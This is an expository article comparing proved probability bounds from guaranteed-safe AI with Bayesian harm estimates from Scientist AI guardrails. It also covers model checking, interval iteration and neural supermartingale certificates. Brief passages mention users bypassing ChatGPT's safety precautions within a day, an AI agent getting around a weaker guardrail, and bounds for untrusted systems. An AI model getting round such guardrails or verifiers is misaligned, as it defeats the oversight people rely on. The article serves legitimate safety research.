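# Proved probability bounds and Bayesian estimates of harm in AI safety

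## What a proved bound and an estimated probability each claim

Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI are two families of proposals for making AI systems safer by quantifying the risk of harm before a system acts. The guaranteed-safe approach would require a mathematical proof that the probability of harm stays below a chosen limit. In the Scientist AI approach, a trained predictor would estimate the probability of harm from the available evidence, and a guardrail would check proposed actions and block any whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The proved limit and the estimate could both be one in a thousand, but they rest on different assumptions and go wrong in different ways.

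### The two proposals

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of existing research agendas. They object that current testing can find failures without showing how many remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their proposed approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically what may follow from the AI system's actions, usually with probabilities. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes, with some quantitative assurance, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model a set of traffic scenarios with models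 of the other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. The AI itself can remain a black box, as long as its behaviour, or the particular output it proposes, passes the verifier.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposed Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that has no goals of its own and only explains observations. One part generates *theories*, which are candidate world models that could account for the data. The other part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. To guard an AI agent (a system that plans and acts by itself), X would describe the situation and the agent's proposed action, and Y would be the statement that some harm follows. Bengio and colleagues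 require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, because otherwise the agent might find a way around it.

Both programmes were still under way in late 2026. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, supports the guaranteed-safe approach through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and that runs until the end of 2027. ARIA (2025) dropped the programme's machine-learning phase because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its present director, Ammann, puts the money into tools for AI-assisted proof and applies them to cybersecurity first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight such projects, worth £22 million. Bengio launched LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, in June 2025 (Riehl 2026). In September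 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. Scientist AI was still in development; in July LawZero (2026) accepted donated computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components.

### The two claims side by side

Let H be the harm event, the yes-or-no outcome whose probability people want to keep low. A proved bound has the form

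P_m(H) ≤ p

where m is a stated world model and P_m(H) is the probability of H in that model. This is a theorem. Anyone who accepts the definition of m and the steps of the proof has to accept the conclusion, and no later observation can refute it, because it concerns m alone. The number that Scientist AI aims at has the form

P(H | D) = Σ P(τ | D) P_τ(H)

where D is the data and the sum runs over theories τ. P_τ(H) is the probability that harm would have if τ were true. P(τ | D) is the theory's *posterior*, its weight once the data are in. Bayes' rule makes that weight proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ), that is, to the theory's *prior* (its weight before the data) times the probability of the data under the theory. The whole sum is the *posterior predictive probability* of harm.

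A proved bound and an estimated probability can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An AI system that runs a waterworks proposes to raise the chlorine dose, and H is the event that chlorine exceeds the safe limit within a day. In the engineers' model, H can happen only if a valve sticks, which has probability 0.001, so P_m(H) ≤ 0.001. Suppose the data leave some room for another theory, on which the chlorine sensor reads low after heavy rain and H has probability 0.4. With posterior weights of 0.95 for the valve theory and 0.05 for the sensor theory, the posterior predictive probability is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.021. If the limit is 0.01 in both cases, the action is allowed under the proved bound but blocked by the guardrail, which uses the posterior predictive probability. The bound is correct for the engineers' model, but that model leaves out the sensor fault, which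 the posterior predictive probability includes.

The guaranteed-safe approach can use more than one model. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to, and one way to do so is to require a proof for every model in a set. For the two waterworks theories, the smallest bound that holds under both is 0.4, about nineteen times the Bayesian average. This worst-case bound ignores how plausible each theory is. Bengio and colleagues also see value in such caution, and would let a guardrail reject an action that is dangerous under only some of the theories, provided those theories are plausible enough.

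The average depends heavily on the weights, which the data alone do not determine. The prior in the 2025 proposal favours short theories, falling exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. Suppose both waterworks theories fit the data equally well, but the sensor theory takes ten more bits to state. If each extra bit halves the prior, the sensor theory gets about one part in a thousand of the weight, the posterior predictive probability drops to about 0.0014, and the guardrail allows the dose. In a language where "sensor" takes fewer bits than "valve", the guardrail could block the dose instead. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question but do not settle it.

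Any error in a proved bound is also on the high side, while an estimate can be too high or too low. If the true value of P_m(H) is 0.001, "at most 0.05" is still a correct theorem, but it is less useful because, with a loose bound, the operators forbid actions that were fine. An estimate of 0.05 or 0.0001 would be wrong, and an estimate that is too low lets harmful actions through.

In practice, nobody can compute the sum over theories exactly because there are far too many theories, so Bengio plans to train a neural network to approximate it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for three things that are easy to confuse: Q for the network's output, P_n for the exact Bayesian posterior after n training examples, and P* for the unknown process that generates the data. Only Q is available when the guardrail has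 to decide.

Their guardrail also compares acting with abstaining. It withholds the output if acting raises the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by more than a threshold. If leaving the chlorine alone carries a risk of 0.001 and raising it carries 0.021, the odds go up by a factor of about 21 and the log-odds by about 3.1. Ammann gives a similar example for proved bounds, a specification that caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The two approaches can therefore try to limit nearly the same quantity, even where the grounds for the number differ.

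### Four meanings of "probability"

People use the word "probability" for at least four things, and the waterworks has a place for each of them.

- *A quantity inside a model.* The figure 0.001 follows from the definition of the engineers' model, in the way that 1/36 follows from the definition of two fair dice.
- *A physical chance.* This is the actual tendency of this valve, this sensor and today's weather to produce an overdose, whatever anyone knows about them. Philosophers disagree about what such chances are, or whether there are any.
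- *A degree of belief.* The figure 0.021 is how strongly a reasoner with the given prior and data should expect an overdose. A reasoner with other data could hold another figure without either of them making a mistake.
- *A long-run frequency.* This is the share of days with a raised dose on which an overdose occurs, counted over many years.

A proved bound is a quantity inside a model. It becomes a claim about physical chance only if the model matches the waterworks in the respects that matter, which the proof cannot establish. Scientist AI outputs a degree of belief, or more exactly a network's approximation to the degree of belief that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues explicitly distinguish P_n, which covers what one can reasonably anticipate from the available information, from P*. They call the predictor "honest" in the sense that its answers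 are calibrated and not shaped by any preference about their effects, and a predictor that is honest in this sense can still be mistaken.

Regulators mostly want a frequency. Dalrymple and colleagues envisage limits on how many accidents of a given size may happen per year. Their example of success is civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. Neither proposal yields such a figure directly. Deriving a frequency from a proved bound requires assuming that the model stays accurate over all the cases counted. Deriving one from a degree of belief requires *calibration*, which means that events given probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. Calibration has to be checked against outcomes, and Bayes' rule does not ensure it when the prior or the set of theories is poor.

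The 2026 paper also contains a theorem that bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. This probability is taken over the possible results of training, so it is not the risk of any particular action. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions.

### Both kinds of number in the 2024 definition

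The 2024 paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows guarantees other than proofs, so proofs and estimates do not neatly separate it from Scientist AI. Definition 3.1 requires a quantitative guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and overstate them where feasible. The verifier should provide a proof certificate (an object that a simple check can confirm), a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee, or something comparable. An asymptotic guarantee is an assurance that the answer approaches the correct one as computation grows. Dalrymple and colleagues intend it for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the harm, and they count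 an earlier version of Bengio's programme among the central examples of guaranteed-safe AI.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a narrower description, of systems guaranteed to meet their specification or to meet it with a probability that can be guaranteed. An estimate that only converges would not fit that description well.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component on a separate scale, by how much safety an option would give if it worked. World models run from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. The table compares a Scientist AI estimate with a proof about a model that engineers wrote by hand. The world-model levels in the table come directly from the paper, and the others follow from its descriptions of the levels.

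| Component | Scientist AI estimate | Proof about a hand-written model |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Level 2: a learned distribution over causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have proposed | Level 4 or 5: a verified abstraction of physical law, or a specification that holds in all possible worlds |
| Specification | Level 2: natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | Level 3: a limited safety property, hand-written in a formal language |
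| Verifier | Level 6: probabilistic inference that converges in the limit | Level 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

According to the paper, a learned world model could rise from level 2 to level 4 if it passed further checks. The paper's ranking of hand-written models seems too high, since engineers often write models that nobody has derived from physics. Many hand-written models would fit better at level 3, which describes a causal model that domain experts have fully audited.

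On the verifier scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, a strong guarantee requires level 8, 9 or 10. Converging inference, at level 6, therefore counts as a guarantee under the definition but not a strong one. Level 8 adds a formula, which level 6 lacks, for how far off the answer may be after a finite amount of computation. For example, suppose we simulate a world model 10,000 times, independently, and count the runs that end in harm. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the observed share will be within about 0.016 of the model's true probability in at least 99% of such experiments. That bound is useful, but far too coarse to confirm a risk of 0.001. At level 9 the verifier's figure is never below the true probability in the world model, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

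The scales are separate, so a high level on one can go with a low level on another. For example, a level 9 verifier could prove a sound bound about a level 2 world model, which is learned from data.

### Three sources of error

Three different gaps can separate either number from what happens at the waterworks.

**The calculation.** Suppose the exact posterior predictive probability is 0.021 and the network returns 0.008. The guardrail then allows an action it should have blocked, even though nothing was wrong with the theories or their weights. In the 2026 paper's notation, Q differs from P_n. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to close this gap because their training objective has a single optimum, at which the network returns the correct probability, though they acknowledge that real training stops short of it. A proof leaves less room for such errors. Finding one may take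 enormous effort, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so the people relying on the result need to trust only the checker. If a verifier runs out of time, it returns a looser bound or none.

The theorem takes the engineers' figure of 0.001 for the valve as given, and the proof is equally valid whether the figure is right or wrong. If the figure comes from two failures in 2,000 days, the evidence is thin, because a valve that fails at three times that rate would still show two failures or fewer in about 6% of such records. Bayesian averaging suits this problem because it spreads weight over all the failure rates that the record allows. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrast it with ordinary training, which can produce a network that relies on one of two equally good explanations and leaves out the one under which an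 action is harmful. The averaging still starts from a prior, and a small amount of data will do little to correct a bad one.

**What the model leaves out.** Suppose a night-shift worker adds chlorine by hand whenever the sensor reads low. Neither the valve theory nor the sensor theory includes this worker, so the true process is missing from the set of models, which statisticians call *misspecification*. More computation will not help, and more data will only shift weight among theories that are all wrong. The guaranteed-safe remedy is to use a deliberately permissive model, which allows the worker any action from a broad set without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every one of those actions, which results in a weaker bound, or no proof at all. Bengio's remedy is to put no limit on the length of theories, so that almost any mechanism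 can be described by some theory. Whether that theory gets enough weight to change the estimate depends again on the prior and the data.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for a wrong model. If there is reason to believe that the world model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.001 and n at 1,000, this bound is about 0.37, even if the proof is flawless. The value of ε is itself a degree of belief, not a proved quantity. Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for such guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

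## A hand-written Markov model checked by computer

A *Markov chain* is about the simplest world model that allows a proved bound on harm. It has a finite list of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each state next. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds choices. In each state someone or something picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next move. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot on a grid. The state is the robot's position. The action "move east" usually takes it one square east, but if its navigation fails it may end up one square north. A rule for picking actions is called a *strategy*, and fixing one turns an MDP into a Markov chain.

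### The three-state machine

Suppose engineers model an AI system's work on a task using three states: working, harm and safely finished. At each step, a working system causes harm with probability 0.001, finishes safely with probability 0.099 and carries on with probability 0.9. The other two states are final. The harm event H occurs if the system ever reaches the harm state.

Let x be the probability of H for a working system. Either harm comes at the next step, or the system carries on and faces the same prospects again, so

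x = 0.001 + 0.9x

and therefore x = 0.01. Adding up the steps gives the same answer, since 0.001 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.001 × 10.

It is often easier to check a proposed bound than to find the exact value. Any x between 0 and 1 that satisfies

0.001 + 0.9x ≤ x

is an upper bound on the probability of harm, and so serves as a certificate. For example, 0.012 passes because 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.012 = 0.0118, while 0.009 fails because 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.0091.

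To see why the check works, let h_k be the probability of harm within k steps. At the start, h_0 = 0, which is at most x. If h_k ≤ x, then h_{k+1} = 0.001 + 0.9h_k ≤ 0.001 + 0.9x ≤ x. So the probability of harm within any number of steps is at most x, and so is the probability of eventual harm. The proof doesn't depend on the exact answer, 0.01, and the person checking the certificate doesn't need to know how 0.012 was found. In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues, the chain is the world model, "harm with probability at most 0.012" is the specification, and a person doing the arithmetic by hand could be the verifier.

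### Many states and choices among actions

For a larger chain, the certificate is a list with one number x(s) for each state s. It must give 1 to every harm state, and at every other state it must satisfy

Σ P(s, s′) x(s′) ≤ x(s)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all s′. If the list passes at every state, then each x(s) is an upper bound on the probability of harm starting from s. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, derive this rule from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a general result about functions whose output never falls when their input rises. The true harm probabilities are the smallest solution of the chain's equations, and the theorem implies that no list that passes can lie below them.

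A list of correct bounds can still fail the check, because the bounds also have to fit together. Suppose the three-state machine also has a starting state that always leads to the working state. The bounds 0.01 for starting and 0.012 for working are both correct, but the check fails at the starting state because its bound is lower than the working state's.

In an MDP, the inequality has to hold for every action in every state. The bound then holds under every strategy, even one that depends on the whole history. For example, suppose the machine can also work at a fast pace, with probability 0.004 of harm, 0.196 of a safe finish and 0.8 of carrying on. Now 0.012 fails, because 0.004 + 0.8 × 0.012 = 0.0136, but 0.02 passes at both paces. The machine therefore causes harm with probability at most 2%, whichever pace it uses at each step. A weaker check requires only one action in each state to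 pass. Under this check 0.012 is still a certificate, but it only proves that some strategy keeps the risk to at most 1.2%. For an untrusted AI system, the bound over all strategies is the useful one, because it holds however the system chooses its actions.

Lower bounds, which a safety guarantee doesn't need, are harder to certify. If a machine can idle forever, the equation for its idle state is x = x, which every number satisfies, although the true probability of harm is 0. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second list of numbers to certificates for lower bounds, to show that the system can reach the harm state.

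### Value iteration and its stopping rule

A computer has to find the numbers for larger models. *Probabilistic model checkers*, such as PRISM and Storm, take a Markov model and compute the probability of reaching given states. Linear programming can do this exactly, but Brázdil and colleagues note that it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. PRISM and Storm use forms of *value iteration* by default, which starts with 1 for the harm states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. After k rounds the value is h_k, the probability of harm within k steps. For the three-state machine the values are 0.001, 0.0019, 0.00271 and so on, rising towards 0.01.

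The usual rule was to stop when two successive rounds differed by less than a chosen tolerance. This can give a badly wrong answer, because a small change between rounds may only mean that the model moves slowly. For example, a slower machine might at each step cause harm with probability 0.00005, end safely with probability 0.00005 and otherwise stay as it is. The two endings are equally likely, so the probability of eventual harm is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the program would stop after the first round with an answer of 0.00005, one ten-thousandth of the correct value. With a tolerance of one in a million, it would run for about 39,000 rounds and stop near 0.49, an error of 0.01, which is still ten thousand times the tolerance.

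The certificate check catches this mistake. For x = 0.00005, the left-hand side, 0.00005 + 0.9999x, is about 0.0001, which is greater than x.

An earlier tutorial had pointed out that the stopping rule carried no guarantee. In 2014, Haddad and Monmege's *Reachability in MDPs* showed how large the error could be and how to avoid it. Their example has 21 states in a row, with a target at one end and a dead end at the other. The system starts in the middle and moves to one side or the other. After that, each step either takes it further out or returns it to the middle, with equal probability. By symmetry, it reaches the target with probability 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM returned 0.000977 and reported convergence. A relative version of the rule, which compares the change with the size of the value, gave 0.198.

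The flaw also affected more realistic models. Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), found the same stopping rule in PRISM and two other model checkers, MRMC and IscasMC. They compared PRISM's results on 294 standard benchmark problems with exact or more reliable values. PRISM missed the requested precision of one in a million on 67 of the problems, although no error was larger than 0.01. Value iteration was much less accurate on a simplified model of an error handler, giving a probability of 0.329 instead of 0.687. Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping too early understates the probability of harm and can make a system look safer than it is.

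### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege's fix, *interval iteration*, adds a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. On the slow machine, the gap after k rounds is 0.9999^k. It falls to 0.0001 after about 92,000 rounds, when the bounds are 0.49995 and 0.50005. On the 21-state example, interval iteration took 10,548 steps to place the answer between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

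The upper sequence can get stuck if the system can stay forever within some set of states. An idle state, for example, would keep its starting value of 1. Haddad and Monmege therefore merge such sets of states before they start. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues independently developed a similar method with lower and upper bounds in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014). Baier and colleagues later built interval iteration into PRISM and extended it to expected costs.

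Interval iteration can be slow. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) describe a small MDP on which it took about 300,000 rounds in both PRISM and Storm. The correct answer was 0.75, but both programs had returned 0.7248 with the old stopping rule. Their alternative also tracks the probability that the system is still undecided after k steps, and uses it to bound the harm still to come. On the slow machine this gives the exact answer after one round. The machine leaves the working state with probability 0.0001 per step, and half of that probability leads to harm, so half of the remaining undecided probability must also end in harm. On their benchmarks the method was about 20% faster on average.

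### Certificates and verified software

Even when an algorithm is correct, the software or the description of it can contain errors. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. Rounding can also cause errors, because computers normally store numbers to a limited number of digits. In exact fractions, 0.01 passes the certificate check for the three-state machine, but 0.00999999 fails.

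Chatterjee and colleagues deal with such errors by checking each result separately. They modified Storm to output a certificate along with its answer, and wrote a separate program that checks the certificate in exact fractions. They also proved, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that a list that passes the check is a correct bound, and generated the checker's code from that proof. (A proof assistant is a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows by the rules of logic.)

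At first, rounding errors made many of the certificates from interval iteration invalid. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced the problem by rounding lower values down and upper values up, and by mixing each new value with the previous one. Their two main methods together certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems, with each run limited to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Runs on models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while runs on models with more than ten million states usually timed out. The verified checker usually took at most 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states.

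Kohlen and colleagues instead verified interval iteration itself. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that their program, including its low-level code and its rounding, returns correct lower and upper bounds. The program was about as fast as unverified ones on 49 benchmark problems with one million to 100 million states. Their theorem does not guarantee that the bounds end up close together, although they did in every test.

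Both projects still rely on unverified software to turn the engineers' description into a list of states and probabilities. A mistake in this step could produce a valid proof about the wrong chain.

The size limits also matter more than they might seem, because a plant with 27 valves, each either working or stuck, already has 2^27 states, or about 134 million. Brázdil and colleagues (2024) avoid building the whole model by following sampled paths and updating the bounds only for the states on them. For some models, a small fraction of the states is enough for a tight bound. Systems with continuous quantities, such as speed or temperature, have infinitely many states, so their certificates have to be functions instead of finite lists.

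### Cheaper proofs and the choice of model

Model checkers automate proofs about finite Markov models, but proofs about ordinary software used to take a lot of expert work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

AI has since greatly reduced the labour such work takes. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes AI agents that, with almost no human labour, wrote specifications and proved over 1,200 theorems about three real codebases. They also found bugs in a drone autopilot. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof assistant checks such proofs mechanically,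 but users still have to make sure the theorem means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about the proof assistant Lean, recommends tests to run before relying on AI-written Lean code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the model. The three-state machine is an extreme case because its proof takes one multiplication and one addition, so AI can hardly make it easier. It is still uncertain whether the probabilities are right and whether they stay the same from step to step. Brázdil and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume exact probabilities for a formally defined protocol, but much less so for real-world systems with complicated dynamics.

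Suppose, for example, the machine wears out. The probability of harm is 0.001 at the first step, 0.002 at the second, 0.003 at the third and so on, while the probability of carrying on stays at 0.9. The probability of eventual harm is then about 0.001 × (1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 + …), or 0.1. This is more than eight times the certified bound of 0.012, although the certificate is still valid for the original chain. Engineers could model wear by adding a separate working state for each age of the machine, but only if they suspected it.

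## A neural controller with a learned proof of safety

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so its certificate has to be a function of the state instead of a list of numbers. Finding such a function by hand takes expertise, and the older automated methods mostly search restricted families such as polynomials. Several research groups now train a neural network as the certificate, sometimes together with the network that controls the system. People still supply the world model, as equations with a known distribution of random disturbances.

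### Supermartingale certificates

The certificate is a function V of the state that meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- In every other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value, so V is called a *supermartingale certificate*. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proves that the probability of ever reaching harm from a state s is then at most V(s). The list of numbers that certifies a finite chain is a special case, with the same inequality at every state.

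The bound also follows from *Ville's inequality*. Let M_0, M_1, M_2, … be a non-negative supermartingale with a fixed starting value. For any λ > 0, the probability that the sequence ever reaches λ is at most M_0/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20.

To prove the inequality, we freeze the sequence when it first reaches λ. The frozen sequence still does not rise in expectation, so its expected value after n steps is at most M_0. Its value is at least λ on the runs that have reached λ by then and at least 0 on the others, so its expected value is at least λ times the probability of reaching λ within n steps. That probability is therefore at most M_0/λ. Since this bound holds for every n, it also holds for the probability of ever reaching λ.

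For the safety bound, let M_n be the value of V after n steps, stop the system if it enters a harmful state, and set λ to 1. The system cannot enter a harmful state without V reaching 1, so

P_m(H) ≤ V(s_0)

where s_0 is the starting state. (Bengio and colleagues apply the same inequality to Bayesian posteriors in their bound on harm.)

A certificate with a perfectly tight bound always exists, because the true probability of harm from each state meets all three conditions. The difficulty is finding a function that is close to this probability and simple enough to check.

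### A random walk

Suppose the state is a whole number that goes up by 1 with probability 0.4 and down by 1 with probability 0.6. Harm lies at 10 and the walk starts at 5. A suitable certificate is

V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10)

which is positive everywhere and equals 1 at x = 10. A step up multiplies V by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5. The expected factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5 = 1, so V does not rise in expectation. The probability of ever reaching 10 is therefore at most V(5) = 1.5^(−5), or about 0.132. In this case the bound is also the exact probability.

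If the real upward probability is 0.45, the true risk is (0.45/0.55)^5, or about 0.367, nearly three times the bound. The theorem is still correct for the walk it describes, but that walk differs from the real one. At an upward probability of 0.5, the walk would be certain to reach 10 eventually.

The certificate conditions do fail for the real walk, since 0.45 × 1.5 + 0.55/1.5 is about 1.04, but that calculation requires the figure 0.45, which the engineers don't have. They could have used a more cautious certificate, V(x) = (11/9)^(x − 10), which proves a bound of 0.367 for every upward probability up to 0.45, even one that changes from step to step. They would still need some reason to think that the upward probability never exceeds 0.45.

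### The learner and the verifier

To find a certificate automatically, researchers run two programs in a loop. The *learner* trains a neural network V on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever V breaks one of the conditions. The *verifier* then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If it finds a state where V fails, the learner adds that state to its sample and retrains V. The loop ends when V passes everywhere or time runs out. If time runs out, the search has failed, but the system may still be safe.

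For the verifier, Abate and Edwards' group use an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that there are none. The learner may estimate the expected next value of V by averaging a few simulated steps. Errors in these estimates can produce bad candidates, but the verifier rejects them because it calculates the expectation symbolically.

They tested the method on 17 small programs, such as a loop running on faulty hardware and a robot walking beside a cliff. Four had no linear certificate, but the neural method produced bounds for them in at least eight of ten runs. In another program, a robot starts at 10 on a line and moves 2 down or 1 up with equal probability, and the harm is going above 100. The best linear certificate gave a bound of 0.0991, while a network with three neurons gave 0.0268 after about ten seconds of training and checking.

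Even this better bound is loose. The function φ^(x − 101), where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618), also meets the conditions, because 0.5φ + 0.5/φ² = 1, and it gives a bound of about 10^(−19). A learned certificate can therefore be valid and still overstate the risk by a factor of more than 10^17.

SMT solvers scale poorly to larger networks. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) instead uses *discretisation*, in which a verifier checks a grid of points and uses *Lipschitz constants* to extend the result to the states in between. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input.

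Suppose every state lies within distance τ of a grid point, and the expected change in V has Lipschitz constant K. If V falls in expectation by more than τK at a grid point, it also falls in expectation at every state within τ of that point. With K = 20 and τ = 0.001, for example, the verifier requires an expected fall of more than 0.02 at each grid point.

The value of K depends on the certificate, the controller and the world model. A small change in the state changes V directly, and it also changes the next state, both through the equations of motion and through the controller's choice of action. Adding up these effects gives

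K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1)

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the equations of motion and the controller. A steep certificate or a jumpy controller therefore requires a finer grid. Halving τ multiplies the number of grid points by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four. To limit this cost, the learner also penalises large Lipschitz constants in the two networks.

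There is no known simple formula for the expected value of a neural network under random disturbances, so the verifier computes an upper bound instead. It splits the range of disturbances into intervals, bounds V from above on each one, and adds up these bounds, weighted by the intervals' probabilities.

### Experiments with learned controllers

Žikelić's team wanted controllers that reach a target as well as avoiding harm. Their certificate, V, is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states, where p is the required probability of success. If p is 0.9, V would have to grow at least tenfold before the system became unsafe, and by Ville's inequality the probability of this is at most 0.1. V must also fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches the target. Since V cannot fall forever, the system cannot continue indefinitely without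 reaching the target, and it gets there safely with probability at least p.

They tried the method on three simulated tasks with two-dimensional states: a linear system with noise, an inverted pendulum (a pole that the controller must balance upright) and steering around obstacles. They trained the initial controllers with standard reinforcement learning. Within a three-hour limit, the loop proved success probabilities of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%.

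The loop can also repair a controller. Žikelić and colleagues tested this on controllers that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. When they kept these controllers fixed, the search for a certificate failed on all three tasks. When the learner could change the controller as well, it reached 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on obstacle avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

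A 10% chance of failure is far too high for most safety-critical uses. Higher thresholds are difficult because V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the starting region and the unsafe region. For a threshold of 99.9999%, V has to reach a million, which requires a very large Lipschitz constant and a very fine grid.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to reach only about 13.8. In one of their examples, with a threshold of 99.99%, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They also calculate tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants and refine the grid only where the check fails. The table gives the highest threshold they verified on each task and the average run time at that threshold, on a computer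 with one high-end graphics card.

| Task | State dimensions | Highest threshold verified | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |

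For these tasks, Badings and colleagues counted a threshold as verified if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes. Their version of the earlier method, run on the same computer, reached only 80% on the pendulum and on obstacle avoidance. On a four-dimensional task, the new method reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

The number of dimensions is therefore a more serious limit than the threshold. A standard model of a drone has twelve dimensions, for its position, orientation and the rates at which both change. A uniform grid with 100 points along each dimension would have 10^24 points. The controllers in these experiments were also tiny by the standards of modern AI, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

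All these proofs assume that time advances in discrete steps, although physical systems move continuously. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) replaced the expected change over one step with the expected rate of change at each instant. They kept the controller fixed and trained only the certificate. Each verification took on average about 15 seconds for an inverted pendulum and about 21 seconds for a two-dimensional random process common in finance.

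### Value functions and temporal properties

Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many of its algorithms estimate a *value function*, which gives the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at a target. As the robot approaches the target, the rewards get closer in time and the value rises in expectation. Subtracting the value from its maximum gives a function that is never negative and falls in expectation.

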